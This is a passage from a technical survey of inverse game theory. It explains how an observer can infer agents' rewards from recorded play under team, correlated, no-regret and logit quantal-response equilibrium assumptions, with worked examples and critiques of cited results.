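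Lin, Beling and Cogill tested the programme on a soccer game with 800 states, in which players could dribble or shoot. The observer knew both players' full policies but not where the goals were or how likely each player was to score from each square. After inferring the rewards, the observer played against an opponent who knew the true rewards, in a version of the game where colliding players were less likely to swap the ball.

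| Prior guess | Rewards treated as unrelated: games won | Rewards linked by structure: games won |
|---|---|---|
| Having the ball is good | 0.0% | 49.6% |
| Good near the goal line, or when shooting | 37.6% | 49.7% |
| Good at the goal itself, or when shooting | 37.6% | 49.2% |

The percentages leave out drawn games. A player who moved at random won 22.8%, so the weakest prior did worse than random play, even though its inferred reward made the recorded play exactly optimal. The "structure" in the last column means, for example, that a shot's chance of success depends only on where the shooter stands. This assumption helped far more than a better guess at the reward values, because it lets evidence about one state apply to many others.

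The method works poorly when players have no reason to use an action. When the ball rarely changed hands in a collision, players dribbled all the way to the goal instead of shooting, and the inferred scoring chances became less accurate. The method also assumes that the minimax policy is unique, so the programme does not account for how many other policies a reward would explain equally well.

### Teams

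A team in the strict sense plays a joint policy that maximizes total reward, so every joint action it plays with positive probability must be optimal. If two agents with two actions each independently play A half the time, they use all four joint actions, so all four must have the same total reward. If the team has one shared reward, that reward must be constant across the four.

Lin, Adams and Beling give each team member its own reward and apply the condition to the sum. In every state, the long-run total $Q_1+Q_2$ must be at least as high under the observed joint policy as under any other joint action. For the A/B record, this only requires $r_1+r_2$ to be constant, which leaves five dimensions free. Every zero-sum game meets this requirement, so an observer who assumes teamwork could infer rewards that make the members perfect opponents, unless something else links those rewards.

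The team condition reveals information that Nash equilibrium does not, because it compares outcomes in which both agents change their actions. If each agent has five actions, the team condition compares a deterministic joint choice with 24 alternatives, while Nash equilibrium compares it only with the 8 in which one agent deviates alone. If a team always plays mutual defection, the observer learns that mutual defection has the highest total reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, the observer would then know whether to offer the contract.

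But the inferred reward can be wrong if the players are not a team. Two selfish players in the prisoner's dilemma also defect, even though their true rewards total 2 under mutual defection and 6 under mutual cooperation. An observer who mistook them for a team would infer that mutual defection was the best joint outcome, when it is actually the worst, and more recordings of the same behaviour would never correct the mistake.

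### Agents who follow a signal

Nash equilibrium requires agents to randomise independently, and drivers at a traffic light plainly don't. A correlated equilibrium allows a common signal. A device draws a joint action from a known distribution $\sigma$ and tells each agent only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by disobeying while the others obey:

$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\sigma(a_i,a_{-i})\,\big[r_i(a_i,a_{-i})-r_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big]\;\ge\;0$$

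for every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$. In a Markov game, Lin, Adams and Beling replace the rewards in this formula with long-run values $Q_i$ and require it in every state.

Suppose the signal assigns the agents A and B half the time and B and A the other half. Each agent still plays A half the time. But an agent assigned A now knows that its partner will play B, so obeying requires $r(A,B)\ge r(B,B)$, or $e\le 0$. An agent assigned B knows that its partner will play A, which gives $d\le 0$. Together, these inequalities mean that neither agent prefers to match its partner's action.

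The separate frequencies could not show this because they are the same as in the original record. If the agents choose independently, the correlated condition gives $d=e$ again and adds no constraint beyond Nash equilibrium. The signalled record replaces these equations with inequalities. This leaves all eight dimensions free but rules out the two games in which an agent wants to match, so the number of free dimensions is a poor measure of how much an observer has learned.

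An observer who recorded only how often each agent played A, and assumed a zero-sum game, would seriously misjudge the agents' preferences here. In a zero-sum game, if one agent prefers to differ, the other prefers to match, but in the signalled record both may prefer to differ. Recording the joint frequencies would have exposed the error, because agents playing minimax strategies independently would sometimes match, and these agents never do.

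Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, estimate the rewards and the signal together. In a two-action game where both agents want to match, the correlated equilibria form a shape with five corners, and every equilibrium is a weighted average of them. The method searches for the rewards and weights that make the recorded joint actions most likely. Two of the corners are "both always play A" and "both always play B", which are equilibria however strongly the agents want to match. If a signal makes the agents match every time, all such games fit the data equally well, so the method can infer that the agents want to match but not how strongly. Similarly, if they always differ, it can infer that they want to differ but not how strongly.

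### Choosing among five concepts

Lin, Adams and Beling developed methods for five solution concepts, including the team. Two others are special kinds of Nash equilibrium. In a coordination equilibrium, each agent gets the most it could get from any joint action. In an adversarial equilibrium, no agent is worse off if the other changes its action. The remaining two methods assume that the agents have found the equilibrium with the highest total value, among Nash equilibria in one method and correlated equilibria in the other.

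For the first three, as in the zero-sum case, the method is to find the rewards closest to a prior guess that meet the concept's conditions. The last two are harder because the observed equilibrium is supposed to be better than the others, and the observer knows nothing about those. Lin, Adams and Beling choose rewards under which the observed total value is large and one step of full cooperation would add little to it. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the constraints don't ensure that the observed equilibrium is the best.

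They also assume that the best equilibrium is unique. In the junction game, two equilibria tie for the highest total value, so maximising the total doesn't determine which driver should go.

Agents can be in an adversarial equilibrium even when their interests agree. In the A/B record, the condition makes each agent's reward depend only on whether their actions match, with a separate pair of values for each agent, so both may want to match. Even then, if agent 1 flips a coin, agent 2 can't lower agent 1's expected reward by changing its action. In a soccer test, the information that the players were opponents came from the priors. A player using rewards inferred with the strongest prior won 25.3% of games and lost 24.8% against a player who knew the true rewards. With the weakest prior, the player won none and lost 32.4%.

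The main test used two agents walking home across a small grid. Lin, Adams and Beling computed the agents' policies under four of the concepts and inferred the rewards with three methods: the matching method, the plain Nash method of Reddy and colleagues, and one that treats the other agent as part of the environment. The table gives the error for the grid where the agents have separate homes, after rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1.

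| How the agents really played | Matching method | Plain Nash method | Single-agent method |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a team | 0.0015 | 0.104 | 0.061 |
| Coordination equilibrium | 0.026 | 0.085 | 0.409 |
| Best correlated equilibrium | 0.0013 | 0.089 | 0.287 |
| Best Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0.104 | 0.271 |

The last row complicates what otherwise looks like strong evidence that the right concept matters. In that row the agents played a Nash equilibrium, so the plain Nash method made no false assumption, yet its error was as large as when the agents played as a team. That error must come from its rule for choosing among feasible rewards. The matching methods had better rules for this particular grid. Lin, Adams and Beling used the knowledge that rewards came almost entirely from reaching home, and they credit their results partly to this strong prior information and to tuning. The single-agent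 method did worst in three of the four rows, which is harder to attribute to the rule for choosing rewards, although its rule was also different.

The recordings were also perfect. When the researchers replaced both agents' policies with random choice in one of the 72 states, the error for the best Nash equilibrium rose from 0 to 0.052. With ten such states, it was 0.116.

Agents' actions can give some evidence of their solution concept, so Lin, Adams and Beling slightly overstate the case when they say that the observer must know the concept in advance because actions cannot reveal it. Correlated actions are evidence against independent play, and agents that randomise independently over good and bad outcomes are not playing as a team. But an observer can often find some reward that fits under the wrong concept, so a good fit is weak evidence for the concept.

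### Predicting play without settling the rewards

In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) used a different approach, inverse correlated equilibrium, to predict behaviour in one-shot games. They asked what an observer could safely predict without knowing which feasible reward was the true one.

They assume that each outcome has known features, such as a driver's travel time and fuel use, and that rewards are a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights $w$, the same for everyone. An agent's regret for a switch, say from the highway to the back road, is how much it would gain on average by taking the back road whenever the signal says highway. In a correlated equilibrium no switch has positive regret. Let $R_f(\sigma)$ be the average change in features that switch $f$ would cause under the joint behaviour $\sigma$. The prediction $\hat\sigma$ must satisfy

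$$\max_f\; w\cdot R_f(\hat\sigma)\;\le\;\max_f\; w\cdot R_f(\tilde\sigma)\qquad\text{for every }w,$$

where $\tilde\sigma$ is the recorded behaviour. Whatever the agents want, the prediction gives them no more reason to deviate than the record does.

Waugh and colleagues proved that checking infinitely many weights is equivalent to checking a finite set of linear constraints. These constraints require each $R_f(\hat\sigma)$ to be a weighted average of the corresponding vectors in the record. Many predictions satisfy them, and the method picks the most random one. In that prediction, an outcome's probability falls exponentially with the regret it would cause, under weights that the method fits separately for each switch.

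It follows that if no switching rule would have gained the real agents more than $\varepsilon$, none gains more than $\varepsilon$ under the prediction. This guarantee covers rules that replace several actions at once. Checking only single switches takes much less computation, but the bound becomes $\varepsilon$ times the number of actions. Regrets measured from finite recordings are slightly off, but the number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of switches and features.

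In the test, seven simulated drivers each chose one of four routes home, which gives 16,384 joint outcomes. The formula gives about 2,000 as the number of observations needed to get every regret within a tenth of its largest possible scale, with 95% confidence. But the method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. Counting how often each outcome occurred took about 10,000 observations to become more accurate than the method. The method could also predict the effect of a new highway, which counting can't do. Its prediction error was 3.09, compared with 4.18 for a standard statistical model, 6.8 for guessing uniformly and about 2.7 for the true distribution.

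Counting eventually did better because the drivers were playing an equilibrium with the highest total reward, and low regret does not imply a high total. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013), in an extended version under the same title, acknowledge that their rationality assumption fails in this test. They suggest also requiring the prediction to match each agent's observed average features, so that each agent's predicted average reward equals its observed one under any reward weights.

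The extended version applies the method with this addition to six hotel chains in Texas, using 2,205 observations of whether each chain opened or closed a hotel. The method reduced prediction error by 6.3% relative to a model that ignored all features of the county. Treating each chain as a lone decision-maker reduced it by 4.3%. All the methods predicted equally well whether any chain would act, so the gain came from predicting which one would.

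The method is less useful for recovering the rewards themselves. Waugh and colleagues average the fitted weights over all switches to get one estimate, but their guarantee covers the predicted behaviour and doesn't bound the estimate's error. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues object that the approach only imposes the equilibrium conditions on the recorded frequencies, without modelling the equilibrium that produced the data. The guarantee also depends on how well the recorded agents played, and the prediction may be as bad as their play.

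### Agents who are still learning

All the concepts so far assume that agents have settled into a pattern. No-regret learning assumes only that they have done about as well as they could have with any one fixed action, judged in hindsight. Over $T$ rounds, agent $i$ has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ if

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_i(a_i^t,a_{-i}^t)\;\ge\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_i(a_i',a_{-i}^t)-\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every fixed action }a_i'.$$

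Many simple learning rules achieve this with an $\varepsilon$ that shrinks over time, and some need only the agent's own rewards. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), the resulting frequencies of play approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no agent would gain by ignoring the signal and always playing one action. Play leads to correlated equilibrium if the learning rules also eliminate regret for the kind of switches Waugh and colleagues use.

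If the agents choose A and B independently, each with probability one half, the condition becomes $|d-e|\le 4\varepsilon$, which reduces to the Nash equation when $\varepsilon=0$. Suppose instead that both agents play A for 500 rounds and then both play B for 500. An observer who assumed a fixed Nash equilibrium and looked only at each agent's average would conclude that the agents were randomizing independently, with equal probability on A and B. The no-regret condition uses the actions in each round, and with $\varepsilon=0$ it gives $d\ge 0$ and $e\ge 0$ for both agents, so neither prefers to choose a different action from the other.

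Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, used this assumption to infer what a click was worth to advertisers on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Each time somebody searches, an auction places the ads, and a higher bid brings more clicks at a higher cost. An advertiser's reward is $v$ times its clicks minus what it pays. The observer can work out from the auction records what any other fixed bid would have brought. If that bid would have changed the average number of clicks by $\Delta P$ and the average payment by $\Delta C$, the condition is

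$$v\,\Delta P\;\le\;\Delta C+\varepsilon.$$

Suppose a lower bid would have lost an advertiser 100 clicks in a week and saved $80. If the advertiser has no regret, a click must be worth at least $0.80. If a higher bid would have brought 100 more clicks for an extra $150, a click is worth at most $1.50. Allowing $20 of regret over the week widens the range to $0.60 to $1.70. The lower bound can sometimes exceed the upper bound, in which case no value fits until the observer allows more regret.

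The inference works as well as it does because almost all of the reward is known. Payments are in dollars, so the observer cannot rescale the reward or set it to zero, and only one number per ad remains unknown. Dropping the equilibrium assumption also requires little extra data. Nekipelov and colleagues found that, under their weakest smoothness conditions, the error shrinks with the number of auctions $N$ almost as fast as in earlier work that assumed equilibrium, slower only by a factor of $(\log N)^{1/3}$.

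They studied nine advertisers' accounts in one industry for a week, choosing accounts that changed their bids often and so probably used software. For each ad, they inferred the value that minimized the advertiser's regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. Almost 30% of the ads in an account had practically no regret at that value. For the rest, regret was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40%. An equilibrium model would have treated all these bids as best responses. On average, advertisers bid about 60% of the inferred value.

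The 60% figure can't be checked directly because nobody knows what the clicks were worth to the advertisers. It also depends on choosing the value with the least regret. An advertiser who is still experimenting may have substantial regret under its true value and less under another, which would then be chosen instead. Nekipelov and colleagues also assume that the value stayed fixed all week, and they suspect that this was false for a few ads whose bids exceeded their inferred value.

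Later work on the same market supports the learning assumption but casts doubt on the assumed form of the reward. *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (2020) found that regret-based methods predicted bids about as well as standard forecasting when conditions stayed the same, and significantly better when they changed. It also found strong evidence that advertisers value having their ads displayed as well as clicked. If so, a model with only a value per click probably overstates what a click is worth.

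The no-regret condition has a further weakness when agents react to one another, because it compares an agent's reward with what a different action would have earned if the others had not changed their actions. Suppose two agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate because each expects the other to retaliate against defection. If the other's actions had stayed the same, each would have earned 2 more per round by always defecting, so each has a regret of 2. An observer who allowed only a small regret would have to infer that defecting gains them little, and would miss that fear of retaliation is what keeps them cooperating. The assumption is more plausible in a large auction, where bidders have less reason to worry about any one rival's response, than at a junction with two cars.

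## Inference from noisy best responses

Nekipelov and colleagues limited the total loss from advertisers' mistakes but assumed nothing about which mistakes they would make. Another family of models assumes that the more reward a mistake would lose, the less often agents make it. An observer can then infer how bad an agent thinks an action is from how rarely the agent takes it, and so learn from the mistakes as well as from the best actions.

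### Logit equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, applied statistical models of noisy individual choice to games. Each player chooses according to relative expected value, with some noise, and assumes that the others do the same. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of action probabilities that results when all players expect those same probabilities and respond noisily to them. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium exists and fitted the model to data from a variety of experiments.

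In the most common version, logit equilibrium, every agent follows the exponential rule of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning:

$$\pi_i(a_i)=\frac{\exp\big(\bar Q_i(a_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{a_i'}\exp\big(\bar Q_i(a_i')/\tau\big)},$$

where $\bar Q_i(a_i)$ is now the expected value of the action given the others' equally noisy play, and $\tau$ is again the noise parameter. If $\tau$ is 0.5, an action worth 1 more than another is about 7 times as likely, and an action worth 2 more is about 55 times as likely. As $\tau$ goes to zero, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

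*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) applies the noisy rule separately at each decision in games with several moves. Work on Markov games mostly uses a variant called the entropy-regularised Markov game. In each state, an agent receives its ordinary reward plus $\tau$ times the entropy of its action probabilities, $-\sum_a \pi_i(a\mid s)\log\pi_i(a\mid s)$. Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all its actions are equally likely. An agent's best response to the others then follows the logit formula exactly, with $\bar Q_i$ including future entropy bonuses.

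The bonus can change behaviour a lot. With $\tau=0.5$ and the usual reward of 1 for crossing and 0 for waiting, a driver alone at the junction crosses with a probability of about 58% each second without the bonus. With the bonus, the probability falls to 28%, because crossing ends the game and the driver receives no more bonuses. An observer who saw the 28% driver and used the model without the bonus would infer that the driver enjoys waiting, with a reward of about 0.27 per second. So the observer has to decide whether agents like being unpredictable or are just bad at choosing, and can't tell which from the record of one driver.

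### From frequencies to rewards

With the bonus included, the value of a state is $V_i(s)=\tau\log\sum_{a_i}\exp(\bar Q_i(s,a_i)/\tau)$. Taking the logarithm of the logit formula therefore gives $\tau\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)=\bar Q_i(s,a_i)-V_i(s)$. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so

$$\bar r_i(s,a_i)=\tau\log\pi_i(a_i\mid s)+V_i(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)\,V_i(s').$$

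As before, $\bar r_i$ and $\bar P_i$ are averages over the other agents' actions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved the single-agent version in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. If a policy gives every action nonzero probability, then for any choice of values $V$, exactly one reward produces both the policy and those values. Freihaut and Ramponi apply the formula to each agent's induced single-agent problem.

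The formula for exact Nash equilibrium was the same, except that it had an unknown penalty $A_i$ in place of $-\tau\log\pi_i$. For an action the agent never took, that penalty could be any nonnegative number. With noisy best responses, the observer can calculate the penalty from how often the agent takes the action. An action taken 1% of the time has a penalty of $4.6\tau$, and one taken 0.1% of the time has a penalty of $6.9\tau$. An agent with $k$ actions still gives $k-1$ conditions per state, but noise turns the inequalities among them into equations.

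Suppose two agents each gain 2 by matching the other's choice of A or B, whichever it is, and both play A about 98% of the time, which is a logit equilibrium for $\tau=0.5$. As before, $d$ and $e$ are an agent's gains from matching when the partner plays A and B respectively. An observer who knows $\tau$ gets one equation for each agent:

$$0.979\,d-0.021\,e=1.915.$$

If $e$ is 2, $d$ is 2, and if $e$ is −10, $d$ is 1.74. The record therefore gives a fairly good estimate of $d$, whereas an exact Nash equilibrium in which both agents always play A would show only that $d\ge 0$. But the record gives almost no information about $e$, because the partner rarely plays B. The game with $e=-10$, in which A is the better choice whatever the partner does, is very different from the game with $e=2$, in which both agents want to match.

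For the two agents who each play A half the time, the logit formula again gives $d=e$, so even with noise an observer can't tell whether both are trying to match or one is chasing and the other evading.

Freihaut and Ramponi use their stag hunt to work through a more favourable case, in which the observer knows that both hunters have the same rewards. One hunts stag 78% of the time and the other 89%, with noise parameters that work out as 2 and 1. (Freihaut and Ramponi print the first as 0.5, but their numbers fit only if it is the inverse.) Solving the two resulting equations shows that matching is worth about 3 when the other hunter goes for stag and about 1 when the other goes for hare. This rules out the strange stag hunts that were feasible under exact equilibrium. But the example works only if the hunters have identical rewards and different amounts of noise. If they were equally noisy,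 they would behave identically and the second equation would repeat the first.

### What stays free

The observer can still choose $V_i(s)$ freely for each state, as with potential shaping. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant from the same agent's behaviour under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. Changing the other agents can provide the second environment. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) shows that an observer who watches every agent in two different groups can identify their personal rewards up to a constant, if the groups change the environment enough and the observer knows how much each agent cares about the others.

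The observer also can't determine the scale of the rewards without knowing $\tau$. An agent who gains 2 from matching and has a noise parameter of 0.5 behaves exactly like one who gains 4 and has a noise parameter of 1. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) remove this ambiguity in zero-sum games by fixing the size of the reward weights in advance. They prove that the weights and $\tau$ are then both identified if and only if the equations are independent enough and the agents don't choose uniformly at random. The errors in both estimates shrink at a rate of $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ observations.

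Fixing the size of the weights is a convention, and a wrong guess makes both the rewards and $\tau$ wrong by the same factor but preserves the relative weights. When Virk and colleagues varied the assumed size from a tenth to ten times the true size, the error in the weights' direction stayed low. The estimates can still predict play in the same game, which depends only on rewards divided by $\tau$, but predicting the effect of a one-dollar toll or comparing how strongly two agents care requires the true scale. A known payment would determine that scale. For example, if a toll of 1 on going reduces the log-odds of going by 2, and nothing else changes, then $\tau$ is 0.5.

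Any part of the reward that averages to zero over the other agents' actions has no effect on the formula. Freihaut and Ramponi show that in a game with two agents, one can freely choose $V$ and the rewards for all but one of the partner's actions, and the formula then determines the rewards for the remaining action. Noise does not help the mediator in the prisoner's dilemma either. Subtracting 4 whenever the other agent cooperates lowers the value of both actions equally, so the agents cooperate by mistake as often as before.

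Seeing the other agents follow different policies helps here too, and Bergerault and colleagues let the observer choose those policies. Their method estimates a logit responder's reward from the responses so far, then plays the policy that would be most informative about what is still uncertain. After $K$ rounds, the loss from acting on the estimate is of order $d/\sqrt K$, where $d$ is now the number of unknown reward weights, and they prove that no method can improve on the $1/\sqrt K$ rate. In a simulation of rangers and poachers, the method did about as well as or better than all the alternatives, including some that observed equilibrium play.

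The guarantee requires a warm-up phase whose length grows exponentially with the size of the rewards relative to the noise. A delay of this kind is hard to avoid when the evidence consists of mistakes, because mistakes quickly become rare as the noise falls. Halving the noise level $\tau$ turns a mistake made 1% of the time into one made about 0.01% of the time, so the observer has to wait a hundred times as long to see it.

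### Is there only one equilibrium?

Freihaut and Ramponi turned to noisy play largely because, in their account, entropy-regularised Markov games have a unique equilibrium. They take this claim from earlier work by Leonardos and colleagues without proving it, and they state no condition on the rewards or the amount of noise.

As a general claim it is wrong, and the two agents who each gain 2 from matching are a counterexample. If the partner plays A with probability $y$, then A is worth $2(2y-1)$ more than B, and the agent plays A with probability

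$$x=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-2(2y-1)/\tau\big)}.$$

In equilibrium $x=y$, and $x=y=1/2$ is always a solution. Near that point, a small change in the partner's probability changes the agent's own by $1/\tau$ times as much. If $\tau$ is at least 1, the change does not grow as the agents respond to each other, and there is no other equilibrium. If $\tau$ is smaller, the change grows and two more equilibria appear. At $\tau=0.5$, the agents may play A with a probability of about 0.98, 0.5 or 0.02, depending on the equilibrium.

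More noise removes the extra equilibria in this game, but not in every Markov game, because the bonus grows with the noise. Suppose two agents move to a state where each has two actions forever if they match, and to a state where each has only one if they don't. All ordinary rewards are zero. With $\gamma=0.9$, the bonuses make matching worth about $6.2\tau$ more than not matching, so there are three equilibria however large $\tau$ is.

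A game can have several logit equilibria, but two related results make it easy to assume there is only one. First, McKelvey and Palfrey proved that in almost all games, following the logit equilibrium from very noisy play as the noise falls to zero leads to a single Nash equilibrium. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* shows where this path leads in coordination games with two actions per agent. However, other logit equilibria can exist off the path, and real agents may be playing one of those. Second, two-agent zero-sum games with the entropy bonus have exactly one equilibrium.

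Most of Freihaut and Ramponi's later results don't depend on uniqueness. The inversion formula holds at any logit equilibrium, whether or not there are others. Uniqueness matters when the observer solves the game again. Even with the correct rewards, a solver could predict that the matching agents play A 2% of the time when they actually play it 98% of the time. With $e=-10$ and $d=1.74$, there is only one equilibrium, so the observer would predict the recorded behaviour correctly but never learn that the agents could just as well have settled on B.

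Freihaut and Ramponi also bound how errors in the estimated policies and transition probabilities affect the inferred reward. In the two-agent case, an observer who can sample every state and joint action equally often needs a number of samples of order

$$\frac{\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,|S||A||B|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\epsilon^2\,\Delta_{\min}^4}$$

to keep exploitability below $\epsilon$, ignoring logarithms. $|S|$, $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of states and of each agent's actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest action. If the rarest action becomes half as likely, the bound rises 16-fold. This is an upper bound, so a cleverer method may need less.

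They identify the reward in one special case, zero-sum games where the reward is the sum of a term that depends only on agent 1's action and a term that depends only on agent 2's. In a game with one state, the action frequencies then determine each term up to a constant. But under this assumption, each agent's best action doesn't depend on what the other does, so the reward can't represent matching or evading. With several states, their equation also contains differences between state values, which the observer would need to know.

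### Zero-sum games with few unknowns

In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues stay with zero-sum games, where the equilibrium really is unique, and take the noise parameter as known. They cut the number of unknowns by assuming that agent 1's reward is a weighted sum of known features,

$$r_1(a,b)=\phi(a,b)^{\top}\theta,$$

where $\phi(a,b)$ lists the $d$ features of a joint action and $\theta$ lists the unknown weights. Agent 2 gets the negative. If the agents have $m$ and $n$ actions, comparing each action's log-probability with that of a reference action gives $m+n-2$ linear equations in $\theta$. The weights are identified if and only if these equations have rank $d$, meaning that $d$ of them are independent.

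For example, suppose agent 1 wins $\theta_A$ when both play A, wins $\theta_B$ when both play B, and otherwise gets nothing. Suppose agent 1 plays A 46.6% of the time and agent 2 plays it 31.1% of the time, with $\tau=0.5$. The two equations are

$$-0.311\,\theta_A+0.689\,\theta_B=0.068,\qquad -0.466\,\theta_A+0.534\,\theta_B=-0.398,$$

and their only solution is $\theta_A=2$ and $\theta_B=1$. So agent 1 is the chaser. If both agents had played A half the time, both equations would have reduced to $\theta_A=\theta_B$. The rank would be 1, and the observer wouldn't know who was chasing whom. Whether the rank condition holds depends on how the agents happen to play, so an observer can't guarantee it by choosing good features.

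A reward that is the same for every joint action drops out of all the equations, so the rank condition fails if any combination of the features can produce such a reward. In a Markov game the equations apply to the long-run values $Q$, so the condition fails if the features can express any function of the state alone. Potential shaping changes $Q$ by exactly such a function. The theorem therefore identifies the reward only when the observer has already ruled out shaping by choosing features that can't represent it.

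When the rank condition fails, Liao and colleagues report a set of weights instead of a single estimate. The set contains all weights up to a maximum size that satisfy the estimated equations within some tolerance. With a suitable tolerance, it contains every truly feasible weight with high probability, and its distance from the true feasible set shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. Liao and colleagues suggest using the smallest weights if a single estimate is needed. For the agents who each play A half the time, those weights would give a reward of zero.

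When the condition holds, the squared error of the inferred reward table is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of order

$$\frac{m^2+n^2+(m+n)\log(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

For Markov games with a fixed number of steps, the method works backwards from the last step. It estimates the policies, solves for $Q$, and computes the state values. To recover the rewards, it then subtracts the expected discounted value of the next state from $Q$, using estimated transition probabilities. The error again falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded episodes, provided that play visits every state often enough. A second version drops that requirement by assuming a simple form for the policies, but it controls only the average error over states.

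The simulations in one-shot games agree with the theory. With two unknown weights and between a thousand and a million observations, the errors fell at about the predicted rate. In a test with six weights and a failed rank condition, the estimated rewards did not settle on the true ones, but the play they predicted did. The results for a Markov game with four states, six steps and five actions per agent are harder to interpret:

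| Sample size | Error in rewards | Error in predicted play |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

With ten times the data, an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ should fall by a factor of about 3.2. In Liao and colleagues' results, the error in predicted play fell by nearly that much, a factor of 2.9, but the error in the rewards fell by a factor of only 1.7, and the last doubling of the data reduced it by just 8%. They conclude that their method is statistically consistent. Their table supports this for the predictions, but the reward error may be levelling off well above zero, which would happen if the data only partly identified the rewards.

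### Noise that can explain anything

All of this relies on the logit formula, which comes from a specific assumption about mistakes. The general definition of quantal response equilibrium adds a random amount to the value of each action, and the agent picks whichever action then looks best. The logit formula follows if these amounts are independent and drawn from the extreme value distribution, while other distributions give other formulas.

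Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that the theory rules out nothing if one doesn't commit to a noise distribution. For any one-shot game with known rewards, and any behaviour in which every action has positive probability, some noise distribution makes the behaviour a quantal response equilibrium. This is true even if the noise must have mean zero and be independent across actions, or if it must have the same distribution for every action but may be correlated.

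To illustrate their construction with two actions, suppose A is worth 1 less than B, yet an agent plays A 90% of the time. If the noise on A is +1.5 with probability 0.9 and −13.5 with probability 0.1, and B has no noise, then the noise averages to zero and A looks better than B exactly 90% of the time. The same construction works for each agent in turn, because the values of an agent's actions depend only on the other agents' observed play.

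So if the rewards are unknown and the noise is unrestricted, play in a single game may carry no information about the rewards. Haile and colleagues point out that this is worse than ordinary ambiguity, where the data at least exclude some possibilities. They were criticizing the habit of treating a good fit as evidence for quantal response equilibrium, not objecting to the theory itself.

An observer who is inferring rewards can't check the assumption of logit noise against behaviour, as an experimenter can in a laboratory where the rewards are known. The inversion formula shows that any record in which agents randomise independently and use all their actions is a logit equilibrium for some rewards. The fit is therefore perfect whether or not people's mistakes follow the logit model, and any error in the noise model or in what the agents believe about one another carries over into the inferred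 rewards.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows for a single agent that replacing entropy with a different smooth bonus for randomness changes the recovered reward but not the conditions for identifying it. Under some kinds of noise, an observer can recover little about the reward. If a driver usually picks the best action but chooses at random in a fixed share of moments, all their mistakes are equally common. The observer can then learn which action is best, but not how much worse the others are. An observer using the logit formula would conclude that causing a crash and stalling the engine are equally bad.

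The inferred values also depend on how the observer divides behaviour into actions. Suppose a driver waits half the time and goes half the time, and the observer records going slowly and going fast as separate actions, each taken a quarter of the time. The logit formula then implies that each way of going is worth $0.69\tau$ less than waiting. If the observer recorded a single "go" action, the formula would imply that going and waiting are worth the same. The difference arises because the formula assumes independent noise on the two ways of going, which is implausible for such similar actions. Haile and colleagues mention this well-known weakness of logit models as one reason to want weaker assumptions.

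Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, replied to an earlier draft of the objection by restricting how agents respond instead of specifying the noise. In a regular quantal response equilibrium, every action has positive probability, and the probabilities change smoothly with expected values. An action becomes more likely if its expected value rises and the others' stay the same. Within a game, agents play better actions more often than worse ones.

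These requirements make the theory testable, and they rule out the strange noise in the example above, since an agent can no longer play the worse action 90% of the time. But they allow much weaker inferences about rewards than the logit formula does. If an agent plays A more often than B, these fairly mild requirements are enough to conclude that A is worth at least as much as B on average. They aren't enough to infer the size of the difference, which depends on the exact shape of the noise.

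Haile and colleagues propose tests that compare play across games. If the noise stays the same when the rewards change, behaviour must shift towards the actions whose expected values have risen relative to the others. Predicting play under new rules also requires assuming that the noise stays the same, and the evidence for this is mixed. Haile and colleagues cite one experiment in which a single noise distribution explained how play changed with the payoffs, but they also cite a formal test that rejected a fixed distribution and a comparison of several games in which a fixed distribution did poorly. Some of the researchers they cite suggest that the noise varies with the size of the payoffs. If it does, a value of $\tau$ estimated at low stakes will give wrong predictions at high stakes.

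*Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) tests a condition that any version of the hypothesis with fixed noise must satisfy, without choosing a noise distribution. The data come from laboratory games similar to the one in which one agent chases and the other evades. The test rejected the hypothesis for all the subjects pooled together, but failed to reject it for more than half of them individually. One possible reason is that people differ in how they make mistakes, in which case an observer should fit the noise separately for each agent. However, failing to reject the hypothesis for an individual is limited evidence for it, because one person's choices provide far less data than the group's.

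## Choosing rewards that leave agents least to gain by deviating

Logit inference uses agents' mistakes as evidence, but it has to assume a particular pattern of mistakes. Another family of methods avoids this by treating the recorded joint policy $\hat\pi$ as the equilibrium and measuring how much each agent could have gained by deviating from it. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown parameters of the rewards, agent $i$'s largest possible gain is

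$$G_i(\theta)=\max_{\pi_i'}V_i^{(\pi_i',\,\hat\pi_{-i})}(\theta)-V_i^{\hat\pi}(\theta).$$

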